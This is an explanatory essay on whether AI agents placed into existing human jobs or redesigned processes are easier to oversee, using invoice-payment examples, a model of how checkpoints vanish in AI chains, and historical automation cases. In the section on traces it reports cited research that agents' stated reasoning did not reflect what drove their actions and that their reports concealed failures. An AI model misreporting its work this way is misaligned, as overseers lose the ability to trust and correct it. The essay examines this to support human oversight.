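# Putting AI into human jobs or redesigning the process around it, and what each does to oversight

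## Two ways to put AI to work, and what an overseer needs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It can look up a record, fill in a form or send a message, then choose its next action based on the result. Organisations can arrange office work for agents in two broad ways. They can give the agent a job designed for a person and leave the surrounding process unchanged, which makes it a drop-in agent. Or they can change the steps, their order and who does them to suit what AI can do, which is process redesign. Either way, somebody has to answer for the results, and must be able to follow the work, check it and explain it to an auditor. Neither arrangement obviously makes this easier.

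### Paying an invoice

At a company that buys parts, a clerk usually opens the supplier's invoice, looks up the purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, types the amount into the accounting system and passes the payment to an approver, who reviews and releases it. Splitting the work between two people follows an old bookkeeping rule called separation of duties, which says that no single party may both start and approve the same transaction.

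A company that uses a drop-in agent gives the clerk's job to AI and changes nothing else. The agent logs in, opens the same screens, types into the same fields and sends the payment to the same approver. An agent that operates software through the screen, using mouse and keyboard actions, is called a computer-use agent.

In a rebuilt process, the clerk's job disappears. Software compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice as they come in, and pays when all three match. People see only the exceptions, such as an invoice for 120 valves when the warehouse counted 100. The programs connect through APIs (application programming interfaces), which are sets of named commands that one program uses to call another. In API-native automation, agents or programs act through APIs instead of screens made for people. Much of it needs no AI, since ordinary software can compare two numbers. An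 agent might be used to read untidy invoices or find out where the missing 20 valves went.

### Where the two ideas come from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the drop-in idea. In June 2024 he described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of the series *Situational Awareness*. This AI worker would join a company, be onboarded like a new hire, message colleagues, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to finish a big project. Aschenbrenner thought the models of the time lacked three things: the knowledge of a company that an employee picks up in the first month, the ability to work on a problem for more than a few minutes, and the ability to use a computer as a person does.

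Aschenbrenner argued that weaker models need "tons of schlep", or tedious effort, before they become useful, because a company has to change its workflows and build infrastructure around them. A drop-in worker would be "dramatically easier to integrate" because it could take a person's place in the existing workflow. He even thought it plausible that firms would still be busy with the schlep when the drop-in worker arrived, so that the economic value of AI would come in something like a jump. This argument is about how quickly and easily firms could adopt AI, and doesn't address whether a manager could follow what the new worker was doing.

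OpenAI now sells something close to this. In February 2026, *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) presented a platform for "AI coworkers" that get onboarding, feedback, their own identity and explicit permissions, and that run "without forcing teams to reinvent how work gets done". Eighteen days later, in *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), OpenAI said that real impact also takes workflow redesign, integration across systems and change management, and that four consulting firms would help customers with these. OpenAI was promoting those partnerships, but the second announcement does not fit well with the idea of a worker that a company can simply drop in.

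Process redesign is the older idea, and its classic statement is *Reengineering Work*, by the consultant Michael Hammer (1990). Hammer complained that companies were using computers to speed up procedures that dated from before computers, when they should have been starting again. His main example is invoice payment at Ford. The company's accounts payable department in North America employed more than 500 people, who had to match 14 items of data across the order, the receipt and the invoice, and who spent most of their time on cases that did not match. Ford got rid of the invoice. Its buyers entered each order in a shared database, and a clerk at the loading dock checked arriving goods against it and sent back anything without an order. The computer then matched three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the cheque. Where Ford installed the new process, headcount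 fell by 75%, compared with the 20% or so that managers had first hoped to cut by tidying up the old one.

In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (2026), Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that organisations should redesign workflows around the distinctive capabilities of agents. They recommend choosing only a few workflows, because each one requires substantial investment. Aschenbrenner expected capable agents to make that investment unnecessary.

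### Role, interface and order of steps

"Drop-in" and "redesign" are both bundles. Each contains a decision about the role (is there still one job, with one manager responsible for it?), a decision about the interface (screen or API?) and a decision about the order of steps, which settles where people check. A point at which a person must inspect the work before it goes on is a checkpoint. For the invoice, the usual bundles look like this:

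| | Role | Interface | Where people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk and approver | A clerk's job under a manager | Screens | Every payment, before release |
| Drop-in agent | The same job, done by an agent | The same screens | Every payment, before release |
| Rebuilt process | No clerk's job | APIs | Exceptions only |

A company can combine features of the two approaches. The interface can change while the role stays the same, sometimes without anyone having decided on it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same kinds of work and found that agents wrote programs to solve essentially every task, even when they had the equipment and training to use screens. A company might therefore give an agent an invoice clerk's place on the org chart, expect it to click through the forms, and discover that it handles fifty invoices at a time with a script.

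A company can also change the order of steps without changing anything else. Hammer suggests asking what would happen if a manager reviewed only requisitions above $500. The form, the employee and the manager would stay the same, and only the manager's check would change. If the invoice approver adopted a similar threshold, the clerk's work (or the agent's) would not change, but most payments might leave the company without a second person checking them. A company that removes the checks between several AI steps creates an AI chain, a series of consecutive steps done by AI in which a person checks only the last output.

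Hammer's other main case comes close to changing only the role. At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, an application could pass through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. The company created a new position, the case manager, who was responsible for an application from its arrival until the policy was issued. Tasks such as credit checks and underwriting remained, but the job also came with new workstations. The invoice example is cleaner. Suppose the company in that example lets its agent place orders as well as enter invoices, using the same screens and with the same approver. Only the agent's role has grown, but the order and the invoice that the approver compares now both come from the same agent, so a match between them is weaker evidence than before.

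The three decisions need to be kept apart because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call APIs the most legible interface available to an agent, while screens reach more software with less structure. This doesn't count against giving an agent a clerk's job, since an agent in that job can call APIs. Job titles are also a poor guide. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) advises managers who hear a vendor describe an "AI team" to set the metaphor aside and ask what evidence the agents pass to each other and which human remains accountable.

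### What an overseer needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, interrupt or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act, as they summarise it, expects overseers to watch for anomalies, resist habitually trusting the machine, interpret its outputs, and be able to reverse or disregard them. An overseer therefore has to see what the agent is doing, understand why, intervene in time and, as auditors would require, reconstruct events later.

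For the invoice, the approver needs to see the payment together with the documents behind it, and to understand why the agent treated a part delivery as complete. Any objection has to come before the money leaves the bank, because an objection a day later can only start an attempt to get it back. If the supplier's bank details turn out six months later to have been false, someone has to be able to find out who changed them.

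Meaningful oversight also requires a reviewer with the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the system, according to *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026). An approver with 400 payments to release in an afternoon may have all of these except time. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewing finished outputs is not enough, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such review misses. But an agent's plans, tool calls and reasoning pile up faster than anyone can read them, and a person may be unable in practice to find out something as simple as why the agent changed course. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it gives reasons to worry more than a measure of how bad the problem is.

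Legibility and auditability both bear on these needs, and they are easy to confuse. Legibility is how easily a person can see what a system is doing and why. Auditability is whether someone can later establish from the records who did what, and on what authority. Suppose the drop-in agent borrows the clerk's login. The work is legible, because a manager watching the screen can follow every click. But the accounting log will show only the clerk's name, so it can't be used for attribution, which means tying an action to the particular person or agent that took it. The rebuilt process may have the opposite problem. Its software can log every comparison with a time and an account, so a patient auditor could establish exactly what happened, while the warehouse manager has no idea why a supplier is still waiting for payment.

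A trace is the stored record of an agent's run, including its actions, tool results and written reasoning. It seems to offer both properties, but the reasoning is the agent's own account and may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. Zhu and Cai call a result "verifiable" only if someone can check it with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. They rank a verified final state across repeated trials above a persuasive transcript. If an agent notes that it has confirmed a delivery, the note makes its work easier to follow, but the warehouse's own count is better evidence that the delivery arrived.

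### Two opposed expectations

Many people would expect the drop-in agent to be easier to oversee, with good reason. People can follow the steps of the existing process because people had to carry them out. The process already has forms, spending limits, an approver, and auditors who know where to look. An agent in the clerk's job works within all of this from its first day, and a manager who once did the job knows what a normal invoice looks like. Redesigning the process risks losing that knowledge and replaces tested controls with new ones.

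*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, January 2026) lends this view some support. Herrmann holds that transparency and oversight are easier when a company has integrated AI only a little into its processes. However, at the lowest level of integration on the scale behind this claim, AI only helps with separate, individual tasks. Delegating an entire job to AI is one level up, followed by organisation-wide processes and, at the top, redesign across a network of firms. The claim therefore favours a human clerk with an AI tool most, then a drop-in agent, and then a rebuilt process.

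Herrmann also hypothesises in the conclusion that the more effort a company puts into integration, the better it meets the goals of human-centred AI, including people's ability to understand and influence the system. This could be true even if deep integration makes oversight harder, because it may also prompt a company to invest in explanations, quality checks and training. But Herrmann says that the levels have no empirical substantiation. The paper draws on two projects in predictive maintenance (using sensor data to foresee machine faults), at a German car manufacturer and a maker of pumps, and neither had an agent doing an office job.

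Pace is also a problem, because existing approvals are designed for work done at a clerk's speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents delivered work 88 to 97% faster than people, so even clear screens may reach the approver too quickly to read.

The opposing view is that redesign improves oversight, because a company that rebuilds a process can put controls inside it. Hammer made "build control into the process" a principle. Ford's old department found discrepancies after the paperwork had arrived. Under the new process, the dock clerk prevented discrepancies by turning away goods nobody had ordered, and Hammer reports that the financial information became more accurate. An equivalent rule for AI would block any payment without a matching delivery, even if the agent gave a convincing explanation or the approver was tired.

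Redesign can also help people understand an AI system, as Herrmann's example of a pump manufacturer shows. The company's machine-learning system flagged unusual readings from customers' pumps without making clear why. Service technicians and data analysts worked out the causes together, then wrote their findings as rules in the company's older monitoring software, which can display the rule that triggered an alarm. This took extra work but gave the staff a system they could follow.

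Hammer's evidence calls for some caution, since it consists of success stories told by a consultant in the redesign business. A built-in control catches only mismatches in the items its designers thought to compare. Ford's three matched items did not include the price, so an order entered at the wrong price would have passed. Hammer also wanted fewer supervisors, which leaves fewer people to notice something odd in ordinary transactions.

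Even a process with a checkpoint at every step can fail in this respect. At the car manufacturer, some of Herrmann's interviewees imagined a largely automatic sequence in which a warning would lead to a repair slot, an assigned crew and an order for spare parts, with a supervisor approving each transition. The plant operators doubted that a supervisor in charge of a whole series of robot-operated workstations would have the experience that comes from looking after the machines every day.

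## How economic theory predicts where human checks disappear

When a supervisor has to approve every step, the company pays for each approval, so whether it keeps a checkpoint depends partly on the cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models where a company would place its checks to minimise labour cost once AI can do some of the steps. Most of the model concerns where in a sequence of steps people check the work. A later part covers roles by letting the company divide the work into different jobs. The model leaves out interfaces, so it treats an agent that clicks through screens the same as one that calls APIs.

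### Steps, checks and chains

Demirer and colleagues treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, each done in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and its output goes straight into another AI step, so nobody checks it.

In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist might define the question and give the presentation without AI, but hand the three steps in between to AI as a single request, which makes them an AI chain. The data scientist then checks the draft report, but not the data search or the analysis behind it. In this model, a person always checks an AI step that stands alone, so automation happens only inside chains.

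Let *t* be the minutes a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt at a step, and *q* the probability that an attempt is good. After a bad attempt, the AI tries again and the person checks again. A good result takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected cost of an augmented step is

*t* / *q*

The final output of a chain is good only if every step went right. If the chain has *n* steps, its expected cost is

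*t*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ is the checking time for the last step. A longer chain is less likely to succeed, but it still needs only one check per attempt. Verification is thus a fixed cost of the chain, and the company has a reason to spread it over as many steps as it can. The AI's own running costs count as zero, as they would under a flat subscription.

### Three steps at ten minutes a check

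Suppose an agent handles disputed invoices in three steps. It reads the supplier's claim, reconciles the claim with the delivery records and drafts a payment instruction. Each check takes 10 minutes, and each step has the same success rate *q*. Checking every step takes 30/*q* minutes, and checking only the final draft takes 10/*q*³ minutes. The company can also chain two of the steps and check the other one separately, which takes 10/*q*² + 10/*q* minutes.

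| Success rate per step | Three checkpoints | Two checkpoints | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 min | 60.0 min | 80.0 min |
| 0.55 | 54.5 min | 51.2 min | 60.1 min |
| 0.7 | 42.9 min | 34.7 min | 29.2 min |
| 0.9 | 33.3 min | 23.5 min | 13.7 min |

If the company had to choose between checking everything and checking only the end, it would switch to checking only the end at a success rate of about 0.58. If it can also use two checkpoints, then three are cheapest below 0.5, two from there to about 0.62, and one above that, assuming that doing the steps by hand always costs more. Checkpoints therefore disappear in jumps, and an improvement of 12 percentage points in the AI's reliability removes two of the three. Further improvement only reduces the number of retries.

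The last intermediate check disappears while the AI is still quite bad at the job. At a success rate of 0.62 per step, all three steps go right in only about 24% of attempts, so the person at the end rejects roughly three out of four drafts. This still costs less than checking the work earlier.

These results apply to what Demirer and colleagues call the short run, in which everyone keeps the same job and wage and the company decides only which steps to give to AI. A company could therefore put a drop-in agent into an unchanged job, intending to leave the process alone, and still find it cheaper to stop checking the intermediate work. But the model does not include a separate approver. Its checks are workers' reviews of AI output, and a company might drop these while keeping the approver who releases the payment.

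### Unreliable steps inside a chain

It would be natural to expect a company to keep people on the steps that AI does badly. Demirer and colleagues show that this need not happen, using three steps with the following costs in units of time:

| | Done by hand | One check of AI work | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last step | 8 | 4 | 90% |

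Considered alone, the middle step should go to a person, because it would cost 3.5/0.3, or about 11.7 units, with AI and 6 by hand. Giving each step to whichever is cheaper costs 35.4 units, while having AI do all three in a chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The company saves more than half by giving AI the step it usually gets wrong, and nobody checks that step. Putting a person in the middle would break the chain, so the company would have to pay for the expensive first step separately.

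The saving depends on the reviewer recognising every bad output. About 74% of attempts at this chain fail. If the reviewer caught 80% of the failures, about 37% of the accepted results would be faulty. With people on the first two steps, the figure would be about 2%, provided those people made no mistakes.

In another example, Demirer and colleagues follow an AI system as its general quality rises. The work has one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy. At low quality, a person does both. At medium quality, AI does the easy step and a person checks it, while the hard step stays manual. Past a threshold, AI does both steps in sequence and a person checks only the easy one at the end. At that point, AI succeeds at the hard step only about 40% of the time. Having AI do the hard step and a person check it is the cheapest arrangement at no level of quality. A manager who expected a period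 of close supervision before letting AI do the hard step unchecked would have to choose to pay extra for it.

### When a longer chain is harder to check

All of this relies on the strong assumption that a check takes the same time and works equally well however many steps came before it. This may hold for a program that either passes its tests or fails them, but it's less plausible for the invoice. A reviewer can see at a glance that the payment instruction is complete, but has to open the delivery record to tell whether the agent opened the right one.

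Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, but reply that chaining would still save money as long as each step added less time to the check than it would take on its own. The invoice example partly supports this. At a success rate of 0.9, a single checkpoint takes the least time if each additional step adds less than about 6.5 minutes to the final check. Above 8 minutes, the company should go back to three checkpoints. A reviewer who redid all the checking at the end would spend 30 minutes on each attempt and 41 minutes per finished job, compared with 33 minutes for separate checks.

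Accuracy is a bigger problem than time. Suppose the success rate is still 0.9, and each check catches 80% of bad outputs and never rejects a good one. About 6.4% of finished jobs then contain a fault with three separate checks, compared with 6.9% for a chain with a single check at the end. The rates are close because the final reviewer sees more bad work but also sends more of it back. If the final check catches only 50% of bad outputs, because the faults occurred earlier in the chain and are harder to see, 15.7% of finished jobs are faulty.

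The catch rate matters far more here than the number of checkpoints. A company could chain the steps and use part of the saving for a second reviewer, who checks whatever the first one passes. If both caught 80% of bad outputs and their misses were unrelated, only about 1.5% of jobs would be faulty, and each job would take 24 minutes. Three separate checks would take longer and leave more jobs faulty. But two people reading the same tidy payment instruction will probably miss the same things, in which case the second reviewer adds little.

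Catch rates can't be derived from the model and have to be measured by watching people check AI work, as later experiments have done. The model also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If failures tend to cluster, perhaps because the agent misread the supplier's name at the start, a chain succeeds more often than the formula implies, which makes dropping the checks look even more attractive. Errors in the final draft may also be harder to spot, because every part is consistent with the same mistake.

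The model also ignores the consequences of faults that slip through, because it assumes none do. Suppose the final check in the invoice example catches 50% of bad outputs. The chain then saves about 21 minutes per job compared with separate checks that each catch 80%, but it lets through about 9 more faulty jobs in every hundred. Separate checks are therefore worthwhile if fixing a fault takes more than about 226 minutes of work, or nearly four hours. A mistyped reference number would not justify them, but a payment to a fraudster's bank account might, and that money may be impossible to recover. Companies also keep some checks to deter dishonest staff or satisfy auditors, and a calculation based on labour time does not count those benefits.

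### When the company can redraw the jobs

In the long run, as Demirer and colleagues define it, the company can also divide the steps among workers differently, which changes how many steps each job covers and what the job pays. The steps and their order stay fixed, so this is still narrower than the process redesign at Ford, which got rid of the invoice.

In one economic model, a job's wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and the worker earns this wage even during the easy parts, such as when a professor wipes the board. The labour cost of a job is therefore proportional to its total skill multiplied by its total time. Splitting a job lets the company pay for less idle skill, but it adds a hand-off, in which one worker must tell the next what has happened so far, why, and what state the work is in.

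AI affects both sides of this trade-off. It makes broad jobs cheaper, because a worker who only checks the end of a chain of steps needs less skill and time than one who does every step. It can also make narrow jobs cheaper, for instance by writing the notes for a hand-off. Demirer and colleagues conclude that jobs could become broader or narrower, but do not predict which.

The model has two consequences for oversight that the paper does not discuss. First, the company pays for no skill in the automated steps because no person handles them, so after a few years it may employ nobody who could judge a reconciliation of delivery records, even if someone asked to see one. Second, removing hand-offs may also remove a check on the work. The model treats hand-offs only as a cost, but they are also occasions to explain the work to another person, and a colleague who takes over a half-finished case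 may well notice that something is wrong with it.

### Tests on data about AI use

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the short-run model using O\*NET, a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They combined it with raters' judgements of which tasks AI could speed up and data on which tasks people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence. They also used 13,482 steps in 525 groups from a catalogue of business processes by the American Productivity & Quality Center, a benchmarking organisation. Practitioners had recorded the order of these steps themselves.

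The model implies that AI-executed steps should sit next to each other, and they do so slightly more often than chance would produce. Unbroken runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupational data and 1.16 in the business processes, where shuffling the steps at random gave 1.09. Most "chains" in current use are therefore a single step.

The theory also predicts that neighbouring steps influence each other. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before, and the effect was the same size for the one just after. The difference fell to 4 to 6 points when tasks were compared only within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In these stricter comparisons, tasks two steps away made no reliable difference.

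The third prediction is that AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered, because a single human check cannot cover scattered steps. In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in scattering was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI. In the occupational data, the association was between 0.01 and 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

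The machine-made task orders are a weak point, since a language model might simply put similar-sounding tasks side by side. To test this, Demirer and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to order shuffled steps from 345 documented processes. It put neighbouring steps the right way round 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the full sequence in 24% of cases. They also checked its orderings against records of work that organisations had carried out. It got 79% of all pairs right overall but did no better than chance on one set of travel declarations. Ten differently worded prompts gave much the same results for all three predictions.

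The business processes avoid that problem, but nobody had recorded which of their steps AI performs, so Demirer and colleagues gave each step the label of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. They found a close enough match for only 15% of steps and counted the rest as done without AI. Two neighbouring steps with similar wording can match the same task and receive the same label, which would create some clustering on its own. The scattering result also varied considerably when they changed how close a match had to be, although it stayed negative.

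These data do not record whether anyone checked the AI's output. Demirer and colleagues had to merge automated and augmented steps into one category because the labels for Claude's use did not account for a task's place in the workflow. A person who asked Claude for three things in a row and read every answer carefully would look the same as one who read only the last. The tests support the idea that AI use clusters, though the effects are modest and not shown to be causal. The disappearance of human checks is still a deduction from the model.

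### Point solutions and system solutions

Other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, had already asked when a new technology requires changes beyond the task it performs. Their book *Power and Prediction*, as summarised in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, distinguishes point solutions, which improve an existing procedure without changing the surrounding system, from system solutions, which also change dependent procedures. A drop-in agent is meant as a point solution, while the rebuilt invoice process is a system solution. Agrawal told The European, in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, that the only firms to adopt AI quickly had been those that could use it as a point solution.

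*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) uses a formal model to show how a point solution can disturb the work around it. In the model, a retailer makes two decisions, what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, the person who recommends always picks the bestseller. This is often wrong for the individual customer, but the stock manager can predict it and always has the product on the shelf. With AI, the recommendations suit customers better but vary from one customer to the next. If nobody tells the stock manager what the AI has chosen, the manager still stocks the bestseller, which may not be the product the AI recommended.

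How much this matters depends on what Agrawal and colleagues call modularity, the degree to which one decision pays off even when the other goes wrong. Suppose one person in a shop recommends items and another stocks them. Without AI, both choose the bestseller, which is right for 60% of customers. In a fully modular shop, a right recommendation earns 3 and having the recommended item in stock separately earns 2. In a fully non-modular shop, the company earns 8 if both are right and nothing otherwise. If the two people don't communicate, perfect AI recommendations raise the average return from 3.8 to 4.2 in the modular shop and leave it at 4.8 in the non-modular one. If they do communicate, the returns rise to 5 and 8 respectively. These values are only illustrative, but Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern. Point solutions suit modular organisations, while the larger gains go to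 tightly connected ones that also change how people coordinate.

The theory is about profit, but the same mechanism should affect anyone who oversees the work. An approver who knows that a clerk always follows the same routine can spot a departure from it. Once an agent adapts its choice to each case, departures become normal, and the approver needs to know the reasons for them. The communication a company builds for a system solution might also carry those reasons, if it reaches people and not only the next piece of software.

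Such changes are expensive and slow to pay off. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes the productivity J-curve, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson measured in firms' investments in information technology. Measured productivity falls in the early years, while firms spend money on new processes and other intangible assets, and rises later. Some firms never see that later increase. Six years after adopting electronic medical records, hospitals without a large local pool of health IT workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

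Demirer and colleagues say the jumps in their model explain the J-curve, because better AI brings small gains until it reaches a threshold where reorganising becomes worthwhile. This accounts for the slow start and the later acceleration, but not for the dip. Better AI never raises costs in their model, because a company can rearrange its steps for free and would keep the old arrangement if a new one were more expensive. A real company has to pay for the change, including new controls and records, and it may be tempted to postpone those if it runs short of money before the benefits arrive.

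How far any of this applies to AI agents is still mostly conjecture. The labour economist David Autor discussed whether AI adoption requires organisational change in his March 2026 lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*. He wrote that "we know almost nothing about this so far" because research and theory had looked at individual workers.

### Joint work and individual blame

When a non-modular shop loses a sale, no one can tell from the loss alone which of the two decisions was wrong. Economists have long studied this problem among human workers. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. No one can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed, so either could slack off without anyone being able to prove it. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this is one reason for having a boss, who watches the workers and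 keeps what is left after paying them.

Holmstrom (1982) analysed the incentives formally in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border (2004), in notes with the same title, describes the problem as finding a pay scheme for team members who can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort. If ten partners share the proceeds equally, each makes all the extra effort of working harder but receives only a tenth of what it earns, so they all do too little. Holmstrom's solution requires someone outside the team who can hold back part of the money when output falls short. This threat can keep everyone working even if nobody knows who was at fault.

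An employer does not always need to see individual contributions. *Monitoring Teams* points out that in Holmstrom's analysis, an employer who sees only the team's total result can do as well as one who sees what each member did, if people are indifferent to risk.

That result is little help to someone overseeing an AI chain. It depends on workers knowing how hard they tried and wanting to be paid, whereas an agent has no wages to lose. A penalty for a bad outcome would fall on the person who signed off the final output, who may never have seen the step that went wrong. The company also has a different aim, which is to find and repair the faulty step, and it can't do that from the total outcome alone. In the invoice example with a success rate of 0.9 at each step, a rejected draft leaves all three steps equally suspect. If the share of good drafts drops from 73% to 65%, the agent may have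 become much worse at reconciling deliveries or slightly worse at everything, and the final check alone doesn't show which.

Software can record an agent's intermediate outputs in a trace as it works, whereas the cargo doesn't show what each man contributed. A company that keeps the trace can find the faulty step later even if nobody checked it at the time, but only if the trace is complete and shows what the agent actually did.

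## What happened to monitoring when earlier work was redesigned

Long before AI, companies had to decide what to record whenever a machine took over work that people had been watching. In factories, telephone exchanges, offices and stock markets, the new machine often directly replaced the old machine or the worker, and the wider process changed later, sometimes by decades. Histories of these changes deal mostly with output and cost, but some also show what happened to supervision.

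### Factories

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, which turned all day however few were in use. The first electric motors probably went into factories in 1883, and they changed only what turned the shaft. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Nothing on the factory floor had to change, much as a drop-in agent is supposed to work without changing the office around it.

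In the 1890s, manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Some later gave every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. These manufacturers could then arrange their machines in the order the work passed through them. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures include motors that turned old-fashioned shafts, and nobody collected full data on how factories distributed their power. Devine concludes from engineers' debates, machine designs and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War.

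Manufacturers first bought motors to save coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, and the new layouts mattered more. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to the new kind of factory. Paul David had used electrification in 1990 to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity.

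This evidence is about how the layout and order of work affected productivity. Devine does not discuss whether foremen found it easier or harder to see what workers were doing, though a few details suggest it may have been easier. A broken line shaft stopped a whole room, while a broken motor under unit drive stopped only one machine, so the fault was presumably easier to find. Removing the belts also let in light and cleared the space overhead. But Devine counts these as benefits for production, and any benefit for supervision is a guess. Electrification gives good reason to think that redesign can raise productivity, but almost no evidence of how redesign affects oversight.

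### Why AT&T kept its operators for so long

Telephone callers once asked for a number from an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls. Price (2019) recounts that the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

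*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives two reasons for the delay, besides the poor quality of the early equipment. One is that the rest of the business depended on the operators. The operator who took a call also monitored it, timed it and wrote the billing ticket, and others helped callers who had the wrong number or a faulty line. Automatic switching required new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and customers had to learn to dial. Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers asked for an exchange by name and a dial had only digits. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the digits.

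Feigenbaum and Gross express this dependence in a simple model. A company carries out several activities, and each requires a task of its own as well as one task that all of them share, which at AT&T was call switching. The cost of an activity starts at 1. It falls by α/2 for each of its two tasks that a machine takes over, and by β if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. The last two columns give the cost for two sets of example values:

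| | Cost of each activity | α = 0.4, β = 0.3 | α = 0.4, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 1 − β | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only the shared task automated | 1 − α/2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything automated | 1 − α − β | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the larger β, automating only the shared task makes the service more expensive, although automating everything would cut the running cost by more than half. Substitution in place can never pay when β is greater than α/2. A company that buys a drop-in agent is in effect betting that β is small because the agent can use the same forms and screens as the people around it. The model has no separate term for supervision, but part of β could come from it. A billing clerk could work from an operator's ticket, but a dialled call left no ticket unless someone built a machine to make one.

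The second reason is that automation was profitable mainly in big cities. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Being a regulated monopoly might have made AT&T slow to cut costs, but the state-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

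Automation also changed how many people each manager supervised. Feigenbaum and Gross compared smaller cities before and after they switched to dial, using cities that hadn't switched as a control group. The number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the small number of managers and quality-control staff rose slightly. A supervisor in the old exchange could oversee a whole row of operators doing much the same work. The remaining operators were older on average and probably handled the harder calls. Hammer expected redesign to reduce the number of managers, so the telephone exchanges are a counterexample. However, census records of occupations can't show what those managers were able to see.

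### From operators' tickets to punched tape

When subscribers dialled their own calls, telephone companies needed another way of knowing what to charge. Telephone Tribute's *Automatic Message Accounting*, a chapter from the days of AT&T's Bell System, describes the methods they used:

| Method | What it recorded | How a clerk could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's ticket | An individual call, written by hand | Read it directly |
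| Message register | A running count of charges on a line | Read the total, but not the calls behind it |
| Printed ticket | Caller, number called, duration and rate | Read it directly |
| Punched tape | Details of calls, in code | Wait for a machine to decode and sort it |

The message register was a small counter attached to a customer's line. It moved once for an ordinary call and several times for an expensive one, so a 20-cent call at five cents a unit moved it four times. This was cheap, but mechanisation had removed the details needed to settle an argument about a particular call. The companies came to want a record of the destination, day and time for more expensive calls, and later paid for equipment that printed a ticket with these details automatically.

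Printed tickets still had to be sorted and totalled for each customer, which took a great deal of work. According to Exploding the Phone's *Extra Goodies*, AT&T introduced automatic message accounting in 1948, which punched call details into paper tape. Each recorder served 100 lines between exchanges. It made one entry when the equipment set up a call, another when someone answered and a third when the call ended, with entries for other calls in between. The second and third entries gave only the minutes past the hour. Each night the recorders marked where staff should cut the tape, and an accounting centre used machines to reassemble the entries for each call.

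The tape made calls auditable, because the accounting centre could use it to work out who owed what, but someone at the exchange could no longer pick up a ticket and see what had happened. Billing still required many people. Slade (1953), in *Mechanized billing of AMA toll messages*, reports that billing 140 million toll calls a month occupied about 15,000 clerical employees.

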